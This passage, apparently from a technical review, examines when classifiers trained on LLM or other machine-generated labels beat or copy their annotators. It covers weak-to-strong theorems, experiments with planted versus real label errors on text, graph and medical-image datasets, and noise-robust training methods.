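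Students do seem more likely to copy real LLM errors than random ones. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, had GPT-3.5 mark names in 5,885 news sentences and classify them as people, organisations and so on. Its labels scored only 54.4 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed and false names. A student trained on them scored 62.6 on correctly labelled test sentences, compared with 94.0 for one trained on clean labels. When GPT-3.5's errors were replaced with random ones that confused the same categories about equally often, a student trained on the result scored 68.6. Across the benchmark, students memorised real errors immediately but simulated ones only later.

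Early learning therefore protects less against an LLM's errors than experiments with planted errors suggest, although the student still scored about 8 points higher than its labels. That comparison is rough because the labels and the student were scored on different sentences. Random errors aren't always milder than real ones. When the labels came from hand-written rules combined with other automatic sources, the simulated errors did slightly more damage than the real ones.

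### A student that must beat its annotator

Under certain assumptions, a student is mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well as its annotator. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for tasks in which the answer is a number, such as an essay score. They measure the difference between two sets of answers by the average squared difference, and call the difference between the trained student's answers and the annotator's labels the misfit. Their theorem is

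student's final error ≤ annotator's error − misfit

For a given annotator error, the more the trained student differs from the labels, the smaller its maximum possible error. If the annotator's error is 5 and the trained student still differs from the labels by 4, the student's error is at most 1.

This depends on four assumptions.

- The loss is squared error.
- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer.
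- The correct answers are themselves one of the functions that the student can learn.
- The student has unlimited labels and finds the best possible fit to them.

The proof is geometric. Each function is treated as a point, and the functions the student can learn form a convex region that contains the truth. The annotator may lie outside this region, and training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the annotator. The lines from that point to the annotator and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the annotator by moving slightly towards the truth. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from annotator to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which is the inequality above.

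The theorem compares the student with its annotator, whereas gain compares it with its own starting point. If gap and gain are also measured in squared error, subtracting both sides of the inequality from the student's starting error gives

gain ≥ gap + misfit

Misfit can't be negative, so a positive gap guarantees a positive gain under these assumptions, which confirms half of the sign version. The other half fails because a student with a negative gap still improves if the misfit is large enough to outweigh the gap.

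Misfit alone is not enough to tell whether the assumptions hold. Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that an eight-layer network labelled data for a two-layer one. The annotator was then nearly perfect, and misfit measured how much worse the student was. The same thing happened with the original roles when they pretrained both networks on very little data, which left the larger student with worse features than its annotator. In this theory, a student's strength depends on how good its features are, not on its size.

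The proof also extends to limited data and to students that can only approximate the truth, but with extra error terms that can be large. On two molecular datasets, the annotator's error minus the misfit was sometimes negative. A squared error can't be negative, so the extra terms must have mattered in those cases.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification with cross-entropy, the loss that most text classifiers use. The guarantee requires the student to minimise a measure of the difference between its probability distribution and the annotator's, with their usual roles in that measure swapped. The student must also average the outputs of many classification heads, 100 in some of the paper's experiments. The theorem assumes that the annotator supplies probabilities strictly between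 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning one head on the category names that an LLM returns. Even where the guarantee applies, it bounds cross-entropy, which can fall without any change in accuracy.

### Correcting labels through similar texts

Lang and colleagues study classification directly, with labels that are a fixed function of the text. Their argument starts from neighbouring texts, such as paraphrases. Suppose an annotator labels "visual studio professional license" as Hardware but correctly labels "please give me access to Visual Studio" as Access. A student that treats the two requests alike can't copy the mistake without also getting the second request wrong, which would increase its training error.

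Two conditions make this work for a whole dataset. The student must be robust, which means that it usually gives neighbouring texts the same answer. The data must also have what Lang and colleagues call expansion, so that correctly labelled texts have enough mislabelled neighbours. Take any sizeable group of correctly labelled texts that the student gets right. If the group makes up a share s of all the correctly labelled texts, then at least a share c × s of the mislabelled texts must have a neighbour in it. For a fully robust student, and within limits on the size of its disagreement with the annotator, they prove that

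student's error ≤ disagreement with the annotator + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the annotator's error rate, which must be below one half in every category. With α at 10 percent, c at 0.8 and disagreement at 10 percent, the student's error is at most 8 percent. Without expansion, c is zero and the limit rises to 20 percent, which is no guarantee of improvement.

They tested this on film reviews with a crude annotator. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained encoder.

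| Reviews that received a label | Annotator's error | Measured c | Calculated limit on student's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, as the limits calculated from a tighter version of the formula had suggested. The test covers only one task, and measuring c requires gold labels and an approximate search, so the method is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

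A second theorem covers texts the annotator leaves unlabelled, which matters when an engineer discards labels the LLM is unsure of. If those texts have both correctly and incorrectly labelled neighbours in suitable proportions, a robust student can generalize to them. On reviews that the word rule couldn't label, the student's error was 16 percent for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

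A student that only counts words, an example from Lang and colleagues, would have learned nothing useful from the same labels. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It then reproduces every label from the annotator, including the wrong ones, and gives no information about reviews that contain neither word.

### When fine-tuning keeps the mistakes

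Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat the pretrained student as a mixture of several linear functions, one of which is the correct one for the task. The annotator uses a distorted version of that function. Fine-tuning fits the student to the annotator's labels while pulling it back towards its pretrained state with strength λ. They prove that

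final error ≥ (1/(1 + λ))² × annotator's squared bias + (λ/(1 + λ))² × pretrained model's squared bias + a further term that is never negative

Bias here is the part of a model's error that doesn't average out. The student keeps all of the annotator's bias when λ = 0 and all of its own when λ is very large. Values in between leave some of each, so no number of labels can bring the error to zero. The student can still become better than both its annotator and the pretrained model it started from. Its starting quality also affects the final result, as it does when an engineer mixes machine labels with gold ones.

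Their practical example used Falcon-7B to teach GPT-3.5 to answer like a pirate. Falcon's answers had the right style but contained errors, such as naming John Wayne as the star of a Paul Newman film. After being fine-tuned on them, GPT-3.5 replied in pirate style when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct" but gave no rhymes, although the original model had listed several. When GPT-3.5 was instead given some of Falcon's answers as examples in its prompt and wrote new training answers itself, it kept the style and correctly named Newman.

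If the annotator's errors are random rather than biased, Somerstep and colleagues find that a student with λ = 0 gets the right answer on average and just needs more examples. Random errors cancel only if the student shares what it learns across similar inputs. In the paper's first version, *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), the student copies even random errors because it fits each prompt separately, with one label per prompt, and so has nothing to average over.

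### Why the results are compatible

The theorems make different assumptions about which of the annotator's mistakes the student can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for squared error that accommodates both the optimistic and the pessimistic results. For a student that finds the closest fit in a linear space of functions,

improvement over the annotator = the part of the annotator's error that the student can't represent − the error the student would have even with perfect labels

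Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can represent the truth. This makes the last term zero, so the student can't do worse than its annotator. In the model of Somerstep and colleagues, the annotator and student use linear functions of the same inputs. The student can represent all of the annotator's bias, so with λ = 0 it doesn't improve on the annotator. The misfit theorem gives the same result, since a student that reproduces the labels exactly has no misfit.

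This formula doesn't apply directly to the classifiers that Lang and colleagues study, but the logic is similar. The word-counting student can express the annotator's rule and copies it, but the SentenceBERT student can't do so without also changing its answers on similar reviews. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) also interpret the result to mean that a student copies wrong labels unless the structure of the data lets it correct them.

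A student can avoid copying the annotator's errors for other reasons too. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier theories gave the student: greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions), and early stopping. It shows that a student with none of these can still beat its annotator in linear regression, because a limited number of labels doesn't give it enough information to reproduce the annotator exactly.

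The improvement can be large in idealised settings. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple two-layer networks in which the student's error scales as the square of the annotator's, so a tenfold reduction in the annotator's error brings roughly a hundredfold reduction in the student's. The student improves less, or not at all, if training stops at the wrong time. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another analysis of linear regression, finds that a student can filter out an annotator's erratic errors, but that concepts missing from the annotator's features limit what the student can learn from it.

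Neither the gap nor label accuracy measures how much of the annotator's error the student will copy. In two cases described by Li and Cai, the annotators have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the largest part of the annotators' error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

Unlabelled data can't show whether a student will have a lower error than its annotator either. In another of Li and Cai's examples, two different sets of correct answers are compatible with the same texts, annotator labels and trained students. Under one set, a student trained on the first annotator's labels has a squared error 3 points lower than that annotator's, and under the other its error is 1 point higher. Any method that uses no gold labels must be wrong about which of them has the lower error at least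 half the time in one of the two cases. Li and Cai prove that only a few quantities are missing, which an engineer can estimate from gold labels.

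## Experiments that put a known share of wrong labels into the data

Researchers can measure the damage that wrong labels do by taking labels they trust, changing a known share of them, and training a student on the result. They control both the label accuracy and the type of error. In many of these experiments the student starts near chance, so the accuracy gap between labels and student is positive even when half the labels are wrong. In November 2026, Khan and Misri of Intel published an experiment in which the student already did fairly well, and one set of labels was less accurate than the student.

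### A student that improved on worse labels

The student in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* was Laya, the encoder that got 69.4 percent of the test items right before any fine-tuning. Laya takes a message, a question and a list of named options, and gives each option a probability. To make the training and test data, Khan and Misri gave the LLM Qwen3.8-27B an answer, such as one of twelve support topics, and had it write short messages for which that answer was correct. The LLM then labelled each message without being shown the intended answer, and they kept only the messages where its label matched that answer. This left 2,818 labelled messages for training and 1,065 for testing.

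Laya reached 86.9 percent when trained on the original labels. Khan and Misri then changed some of the training labels and left the test labels alone. For random errors, they picked one of the other options with equal probability. For errors between confusable options, they replaced a given label with the same wrong option every time, the one to which models trained on the original labels gave the highest average probability. For example, some messages about logging in received the label for password problems. The table treats the original labels as correct.

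| Wrong labels planted | Label accuracy | Gap | Final accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | +30.6 | 86.9% | +17.5 |
| 10% random | 90.7% | +21.3 | 86.7% | +17.3 |
| 20% random | 80.6% | +11.2 | 83.5% | +14.1 |
| 40% random | 60.9% | −8.5 | 78.1% | +8.7 |
| 20% confusable | 80.6% | +11.2 | 79.4% | +10.0 |

Random errors in 10, 20 and 40 percent of the labels lowered final accuracy by 0.2, 3.4 and 8.7 points before rounding. Confusable errors in 20 percent of the labels lowered it by 7.4 points.

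The result with 40 percent random errors contradicts the sign version of the claim. The gap was −8.5 points, almost the same as for help desk C in the earlier example, but Laya gained 8.7 points and ended up 17 points more accurate than the labels it was trained on. The 95 percent interval for its final accuracy runs from 75.5 to 80.5, so the choice of test items can't explain the improvement. The errors were scattered over the other options, so the correct option was still the most common label for each type of message.

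Laya's confidence fits this explanation. After training on these labels, it gave its chosen option an average probability of about 54 percent, 24 points below its accuracy. A student model that had learned that about 61 percent of the labels were right, and still chose the most common one, should be similarly underconfident. Part of the drop may instead come from the training program, which adjusts the probabilities to fit a subset of the same corrupted data.

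The experiment can't test the gain version because Laya started from the same accuracy in all five cases, so ranking them by the gap or by label accuracy gives the same order. Both measures are also the same for the two cases with 20 percent of labels wrong, although those cases finished 4.1 points apart.

A second student provides some evidence against the final-accuracy version. Khan and Misri trained a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences on the same sets of labels. It starts with no knowledge of language, so its gap was larger than Laya's in every case, but its final accuracy was always lower. With the original labels, the difference was only 1 point, which could be chance, but with 40 percent random errors the simple classifier reached 66.4 percent and Laya 78.1. The two differ in design as well as starting accuracy, so pretraining may not explain all of Laya's advantage.

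Khan and Misri estimate that 2,818 labels with 20 percent random errors were as useful as about 1,100 correct ones, and that with 20 percent confusable errors they were as useful as only about 455. Random errors did more damage when there was less data to average over. Random errors in 20 percent of the labels lowered the score by 5.6 points with half the messages, compared with 3.4 points with all of them.

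Even the confusable errors were milder than many of an LLM's mistakes. The messages given a wrong label were still chosen at random, so about four in five messages about logging in kept the right label, whereas an LLM may mislabel every message of a certain kind.

Each result with planted errors comes from a single run, which matters most for the small effects. For 10 percent random errors, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. Khan and Misri also used the test items to identify which options were confusable, which may exaggerate the damage from errors involving those options.

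A larger concern is that the same LLM wrote the training and test messages, with the same questions and options. Training on 143 correct labels raised Laya from 69.4 to 74.3 percent, so it could improve quickly by adapting to this material. A help desk's classifier that has already learned the company's categories has less to gain from such adaptation, and labels that helped Laya might harm it. The averages also combine tasks on which Laya started at about 60 percent with tasks on which it started above 90, so they could hide losses on tasks it already did well.

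### Planted errors and LLM errors at the same rate

The same study offers weak evidence that LLMs tend to mix up confusable options. The second LLM, which checked the test labels, disputed 33 of them on questions with named options. It chose the confusable substitute in 16 of those cases, compared with about 9 expected if it had picked a wrong option at random. But when Khan and Misri recalculated which options were confusable without any of the disputed items, the count fell to 11.

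*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares planted and real errors more directly. In its hardest task, SemEval, a model must identify which of nine relations, such as cause and effect or part and whole, connects two nouns in a sentence. About half of the LLMs' labels were wrong, so Ye and colleagues made a comparison set by starting with the correct labels and changing half of them to wrong ones. They then trained BERT on each set of 1,749 sentences.

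| Source of the errors | Label accuracy | BERT's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0% | 65.1% |
| One fixed substitute per category | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.5% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.5% | 58.6% |

The best student was trained on the labels with random errors, although three of the LLMs labelled more accurately. When the wrong label was always the same one for a given category, it was as common as the right label, so BERT had no majority label to learn.

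Label accuracy and the accuracy gap both predict the wrong order for the students of the two Llama-3.1 models. The larger model's labels were 2.5 points more accurate, but its student finished 5.5 points lower. BERT starts from the same accuracy each time, so the larger model also had the larger gap. Ye and colleagues measured the LLMs' accuracy on only 600 test sentences, so the two annotators may be about equally accurate. Even then, if either predictor were enough, their students should have finished close together.

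Ye and colleagues also plotted how often each correct category received each label. With random errors, about half the labels in every category were right, and the wrong ones were spread evenly. Llama-3-70B was much more accurate on some categories than others, and its mistakes depended on how the categories were related. The other LLMs they plotted showed similar patterns, so a majority vote among several LLMs might leave many of the errors uncorrected.

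*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences with graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. GPT-4o-mini labelled books, shop products, Wikipedia articles and research papers. Kim and colleagues measured its error rate on each dataset and introduced other kinds of error at the same rate. The last four columns give the final accuracy of one network, GraphSAGE.

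| Dataset | Wrong labels | Correct labels only | Random errors | One fixed substitute | GPT-4o-mini's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Product-s | 30% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 65.5% |
| Photo | 36% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 66.1% | 59.3% |
| WikiCS | 31% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| Cora-ML | 31% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| Children | 58% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 12.0% | 39.2% |

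On History, a collection of books in 12 categories, GPT-4o-mini was right 68 percent of the time, and the student, GraphSAGE, 66.5 percent. Random errors at the same rate lowered the student's accuracy by less than a point. Suppose a classifier already scored 75 percent on these books. The gap between annotator and classifier would be −7 points with either set of labels. If the classifier ended up with the same accuracy as GraphSAGE, it would gain 7 points from the labels with random errors but lose more than 8 from GPT-4o-mini's.

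In one extreme case, the 24-category Children dataset, more than half of the labels were wrong. Random errors lowered accuracy by less than 2 points because no single wrong category outnumbered the right one. When the errors used a fixed substitute category instead, the wrong label was more common than the right one, and accuracy fell to 12 percent.

GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were often understandable, such as putting the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under Middle East instead of World. When Kim and colleagues labelled Cora-ML ten times, the LLM tended to mislabel the same papers each time, whereas deliberately added random errors affected different papers.

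Kim and colleagues also planted errors mainly on items about which a trained network was unsure, and GraphSAGE still reached 81.5 percent on History, so the difficulty of the mislabelled items does not fully explain the harm from LLM errors. They argue that an LLM does more damage because it steers particular items towards a few plausible but wrong categories. On Cora-ML, however, replacing labels with a fixed substitute did more harm than LLM errors.

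### Groups of items with mostly wrong labels

An LLM's accuracy can also vary widely within a single category. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, clustered the items in five linked datasets by their features and measured GPT-3.5's accuracy in each cluster. In DBLP, a collection of research papers in four categories, GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 64.7 percent of the Database papers, but its accuracy ranged from 21.6 percent in the worst cluster to 81.0 percent in the best.

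In the worst cluster, 21.6 percent of Database papers have the correct label. The other three categories share the remaining 78.4 percent, so at least one of them has more than 26 percent and is more common than the correct label. A student model that recognises these papers as a group will learn a wrong label for them, as with the licence requests among the IT tickets.

To check that their method didn't create such differences itself, Thapaliya and colleagues planted errors whose rate depended only on an item's category. The variation between clusters was 1.1 times what chance would produce for the planted errors, but 15 to 125 times for GPT-3.5's labels. On one dataset, PubMed, the differences were small in practice, and GPT-3.5 was about equally accurate in every cluster.

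Thapaliya and colleagues then had a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, label the same items. Between 65 and 86 percent of its labels were right, depending on the dataset. They report that its errors were still uneven on two of the five datasets. They infer this because CANE, their training method that relies less on labels in unreliable clusters, kept its advantage over the best competing method. With one type of network, CANE led by 7.5 points on CiteSeer, a set of research papers, and by 6.6 on WikiCS.

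This is indirect evidence, because CANE also corrects labels and adds new ones. In tests with GPT-3.5's labels, CANE's estimates of the LLM's reliability contributed only about half a point on average. The experiment shows that a newer annotator still leaves many errors, but gives less evidence of how they cluster.

Students trained on GPT-5.4-mini's labels were more accurate than GPT-5.4-mini on Cora, another set of research papers, but less accurate on PubMed. On Cora, 67 percent of its labels were right, and students trained with CANE or the competing method reached 76 to 82 percent accuracy. On PubMed, 86 percent of its labels were right, and the students reached 79 to 82 percent. Papers in Cora mostly cite others in the same category, so correct labels on neighbouring papers probably helped to outweigh wrong ones.

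GPT-3.5 marked 11,349 names in the *NoiseBench* sentences, which contain only 9,685. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that 45 percent of its errors were words that weren't names at all. Crowdworkers labelled the same sentences, and most of their errors were missed names.

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, used newer LLMs to label the *NoiseBench* sentences and three other datasets. The best labels for the *NoiseBench* sentences came from gpt-oss-120b and had an F1 score of 85.0, compared with 54.4 for GPT-3.5's. The type of error depended on both the model and the prompt. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b's most common error was marking text that wasn't a name, while with a more elaborate prompt it was giving real names the wrong type.

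Students trained on better labels scored higher, but they still reproduced many of the labels' mistakes. On all four datasets, a student trained on LLM labels scored within about 3 points of the LLM. On OntoNotes, for example, the LLM scored 66.2 and its student 65.5, while a student trained on correct labels scored 82.0. When students reproduce errors this closely, the sign version is a reasonable guide, because a student that is already better than the annotator has little to gain from its labels and can easily get worse.

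### How much noise-robust training recovers

Noise-robust training methods try to find the wrong labels or reduce their influence, usually without using gold labels. On GPT-3.5's labels in *NoiseBench*, the best of six methods raised F1 from 62.6 to 65.3. That method did worse than ordinary training on every other set of labels. Training only on sentences without wrong labels gave an F1 of 75.7, but picking out those sentences required the gold labels.

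Noise-robust methods helped graph networks just as little. Kim and colleagues tested 17 such methods on GPT-4o-mini's labels. Fourteen could run on a dataset as large as History, and none of those beat the 66.6 percent that an ordinary graph network reached there.

In their 2026 name-recognition study, Merdjanovska and colleagues tried treating different types of label error separately. During training, their method ignores a word if the student's prediction disagrees with the label and the student's confidence is below a threshold. Because most words are not names, they set separate thresholds for words labelled as names and words labelled as ordinary text. The best variant for each dataset improved F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points on average. Choosing the variant requires some gold labels to show which type of error is most common. When the researchers used gold labels to ignore all the wrong labels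 and no others, the student did almost as well as one trained on correct data, so the main difficulty is finding the errors.

Ye and colleagues reported larger improvements with a method called SiDyP. It first trains BERT on the LLM's labels and identifies suspicious ones from how that training progresses. It then collects candidates for the correct label from similar texts whose labels seem reliable. Finally, it trains a second model to recover the correct label from the text and the LLM's label. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.2 points when the LLM had no examples in its prompt, and 7.3 when it had a few.

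Five of the eight combinations of task and LLM in the first average use SemEval, where the labels were worst. On the other three tasks, SiDyP added between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Its largest improvement was on Llama-3-70B's SemEval labels, where it raised accuracy from 51.6 to 64.3 percent, although only 47.5 percent of those labels were right. A student that already scored 60 percent might therefore get worse if trained on these labels in the ordinary way but better if trained with SiDyP, even though the gap would be −12.5 points in both cases.

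## Experiments that add machine labels to models of different starting quality

The experiments with planted errors mostly varied the labels and kept the student's starting accuracy the same. The reverse experiment trains students with different starting accuracies on the same labels. If the accuracy gap matters, those labels should help a weak student and harm a strong one.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, ran the most direct test of this on medical images. Their main annotator, BiomedCLIP, has 400 million weights and was trained on 15 million captioned figures from biomedical articles. It scores how well an image matches a written description, so researchers can get labels from it with a short prompt, as they would from an LLM.

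### Tissue slides with 10 to 5,000 gold labels

PatchCamelyon contains 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, half of which show breast cancer that has spread. BiomedCLIP labelled 72.8 percent of them correctly. Xu and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, an image classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs, on 10 to 5,000 gold labels. They then trained the same kind of network on those gold labels plus 1,000, 5,000 or 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels. They ran each combination three times and averaged the results.

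The network trained only on gold labels gives the starting score, and the one trained on both gold and machine labels gives the final score. This differs a little from the help-desk examples, because the second network learns from all the labels at once instead of continuing from the first.

The scores are AUCs. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random image with cancer higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. BiomedCLIP's AUC was about 0.84, and the gap in the table is 0.84 minus the starting AUC.

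| Gold labels | Starting AUC | Gap | Final AUC, 1,000 machine labels | Final AUC, 5,000 | Final AUC, 50,000 | Gain with 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | +0.26 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.846 | +0.267 |
| 20 | 0.662 | +0.18 | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.851 | +0.189 |
| 50 | 0.832 | +0.01 | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.846 | +0.014 |
| 100 | 0.868 | −0.03 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.851 | −0.017 |
| 500 | 0.922 | −0.08 | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.844 | −0.078 |
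| 1,000 | 0.936 | −0.10 | 0.908 | 0.876 | 0.857 | −0.079 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | −0.13 | 0.954 | 0.937 | 0.874 | −0.096 |

Adding 50,000 machine labels raised AUC from 0.579 to 0.846 with 10 gold labels, but lowered it from 0.970 to 0.874 with 5,000. Label accuracy can't explain the difference, because the machine labels were the same. The effect changed from a gain to a loss between 50 and 100 gold labels, where the student began to outperform the annotator, as the sign version of the claim predicts.

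A larger gap did not mean higher final accuracy among the seven students. The student with the largest gap finished at 0.846, and the one with the most negative gap finished at 0.874, the highest of the group.

The loss also depended on the number of machine labels. With 5,000 gold labels, the loss was 0.016 when 1,000 machine labels were added and 0.096 when 50,000 were added, although the gap was the same. Each label counts equally in training, and gold labels made up 83 percent of the data in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

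Improving the labels made less difference than changing the student. When Xu and colleagues kept only BiomedCLIP's high-confidence labels, roughly half of the total, label accuracy rose from 72.8 to 83.6 percent. This filtering reduced the loss in AUC by 0.01 to 0.03 for students with at least 50 gold labels, but slightly lowered AUC for those with 10 or 20. Many of the high-confidence labels were probably on easy images, where a student needs little correction.

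### Deriving the crossover

Xu and colleagues explain the change of sign with a formula for the student's error, which they measure as 1 − AUC. With G gold labels and M machine labels,

error = α/(G + λM)^β + δ/(1 + γG)^ρ + ε

- The first term is the error from having too few examples. Its size depends on α, and β controls how quickly it falls as labels are added. The exchange rate λ is the number of gold labels that one machine label is worth.
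- The second term is the error the student copies from the annotator. It equals δ when there are no gold labels, and γ and ρ control how quickly gold labels correct it.
- The last term, ε, is the error that would remain even with unlimited correct labels.

A student trained only on gold labels has no annotator to copy, so its error is α/G^β + ε. For a student with a huge number of machine labels and few gold ones, the first term vanishes and the error is δ + ε. The crossover is the number of gold labels at which the two errors are equal:

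α/G^β + ε = δ + ε, so G = (α/δ)^(1/β)

If α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the crossover comes at 100 gold labels. Halving δ, the annotator's copied error, to 0.05 moves the crossover to 400.

If the student copies the annotator completely, δ + ε is also the annotator's own error. The crossover then comes where the gold-only student is as accurate as the annotator, so the gap is zero. The derivation therefore gives the sign version of the claim only if copying is complete. A student that averages out some of the annotator's errors would still benefit from the labels after it became more accurate than the annotator.

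On the tissue slides, the assumption was nearly correct. Xu and colleagues tested six networks with 8 to 89 million weights, one of which had no pretraining. With at most 50 gold labels, the best AUC each network reached using machine labels was between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's 0.84. But a student can also outperform its annotators. In *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025), the student's accuracy was more than 5 percent higher than that of any of the image-and-text models that labelled its data.

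The formula is less convincing than the measured crossovers. In the derivation, the exchange rate λ is the share of the uncertainty about the gold label that the machine label removes, so it can't exceed 1. But when Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to their results on skin images, they got exchange rates of 1.46 for one network and 3.84 for another. Taken literally, these values would mean that a machine label that is often wrong is worth more than a gold one.

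Each of these fits estimated the formula's seven constants from only 15 combinations of gold and machine labels. Two of the fitted exponents stopped at 4.00, the largest value allowed. In two of the four fits, ρ is so much larger than β that, according to the formula, machine labels should start helping again once gold labels are plentiful, but none of the experiments showed this.

### Skin images and chest X-rays

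The second image set contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions with eight possible diagnoses, and the third contains 112,120 chest X-rays with 15 yes-or-no labels. For the main experiments, Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP only to classify each lesion as malignant or not and each X-ray as abnormal or not, and applied that one result to every category. BiomedCLIP's AUC, averaged over the categories, was only about 0.6 on both sets.

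Machine labels stopped helping once the student had between 20 and 50 gold labels on the skin images, and between 250 and 500 on the X-rays. The machine labels were about equally good on the two sets, but the X-ray task was harder to learn from gold labels, so the student needed more of them to overtake the annotator.

These results help separate the effect of the gap from that of label quality, because the annotator's AUC and the student's AUC both vary. In each row below, the student had 5,000 machine labels.

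| Images | Gold labels | Annotator's AUC | Starting AUC | Gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 20 | 0.84 | 0.66 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Tissue | 100 | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Skin | 100 | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Chest | 100 | 0.62 | 0.54 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

With 100 gold labels, the tissue labels did harm and the much poorer chest X-ray labels helped, so ranking the two by label quality alone gives the wrong order. Starting AUC alone doesn't predict the gain either, since the tissue student with 20 gold labels and the skin student with 100 both started at 0.66, but the first gained 0.18 and the second lost 0.05. The gap between annotator and student matches the gain in all four rows. The match on the X-rays is partly circular, however, because the annotator's figure there is close to the AUC of students trained almost entirely on its labels.

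A comparison of two networks on the skin images supports the same conclusion. With 100 gold labels, ResNet-50 scored 0.715 and a smaller network scored 0.656. After Xu and colleagues added 5,000 machine labels, the scores fell to 0.606 and 0.604, so ResNet-50 lost about twice as much as the smaller network.

A better student doesn't always reach the crossover with fewer gold labels, though. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a benchmark of automatic labels on text, repeated a test with SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific writing, and the crossover came at a larger number of gold labels. Suitable pretraining seems to have helped the student learn from both the automatic and the gold labels, whereas extra gold labels mainly raise the starting score.

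Results varied widely between the chest labels. On "No Finding", the label for a healthy patient, students trained mostly on machine labels had an AUC of 0.284, far worse than guessing, because an "abnormal" result from BiomedCLIP had counted as evidence that the patient was healthy. With 50 gold labels, adding machine labels raised the average AUC by 0.091 but lowered the AUC for "No Finding". For pneumonia, machine labels still helped even when 5,000 gold labels were available.

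Xu and colleagues report that the crossover comes later for diseases on which the annotator is better, but their figures show only a loose pattern. The crossover came at 1,000 gold labels both for edema, where the annotator did best with an AUC of 0.789, and for an enlarged heart, where its AUC was 0.586. It came at 500 for fluid around the lungs, where the AUC was 0.751. These AUCs come from students trained on 50 gold labels and 50,000 machine labels, not from BiomedCLIP itself. If such a student happened to do well on one disease, both the annotator's apparent AUC and the measured benefit would go up.

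### Real and random errors at equal rates

Xu and colleagues also replaced BiomedCLIP's labels with gold labels flipped at random to match its error rate. The tissue students had 50,000 machine labels, and the others had 5,000.

| Images | Wrong labels | Gold labels | Starting AUC | Final AUC, BiomedCLIP's errors | Final AUC, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 27.2% | 100 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
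| Tissue | 27.2% | 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Skin | 20.5% | 100 | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Skin | 20.5% | 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| Chest | 28.3% | 100 | 0.539 | 0.619 | 0.575 |
| Chest | 28.3% | 1,000 | 0.673 | 0.627 | 0.600 |

On tissue slides with 1,000 gold labels, BiomedCLIP's labels lowered the student's AUC by 0.082, while equally accurate labels with random errors raised it by 0.022. Half of the images show cancer, so yes-or-no labels that are 72.8 percent correct have an AUC of about 0.73. The gap for the random-error labels was therefore about −0.21, yet the student improved. This contradicts the sign version, which predicts no improvement when the gap is negative. Laya's improvement on labels with 40 percent random errors also contradicts it.

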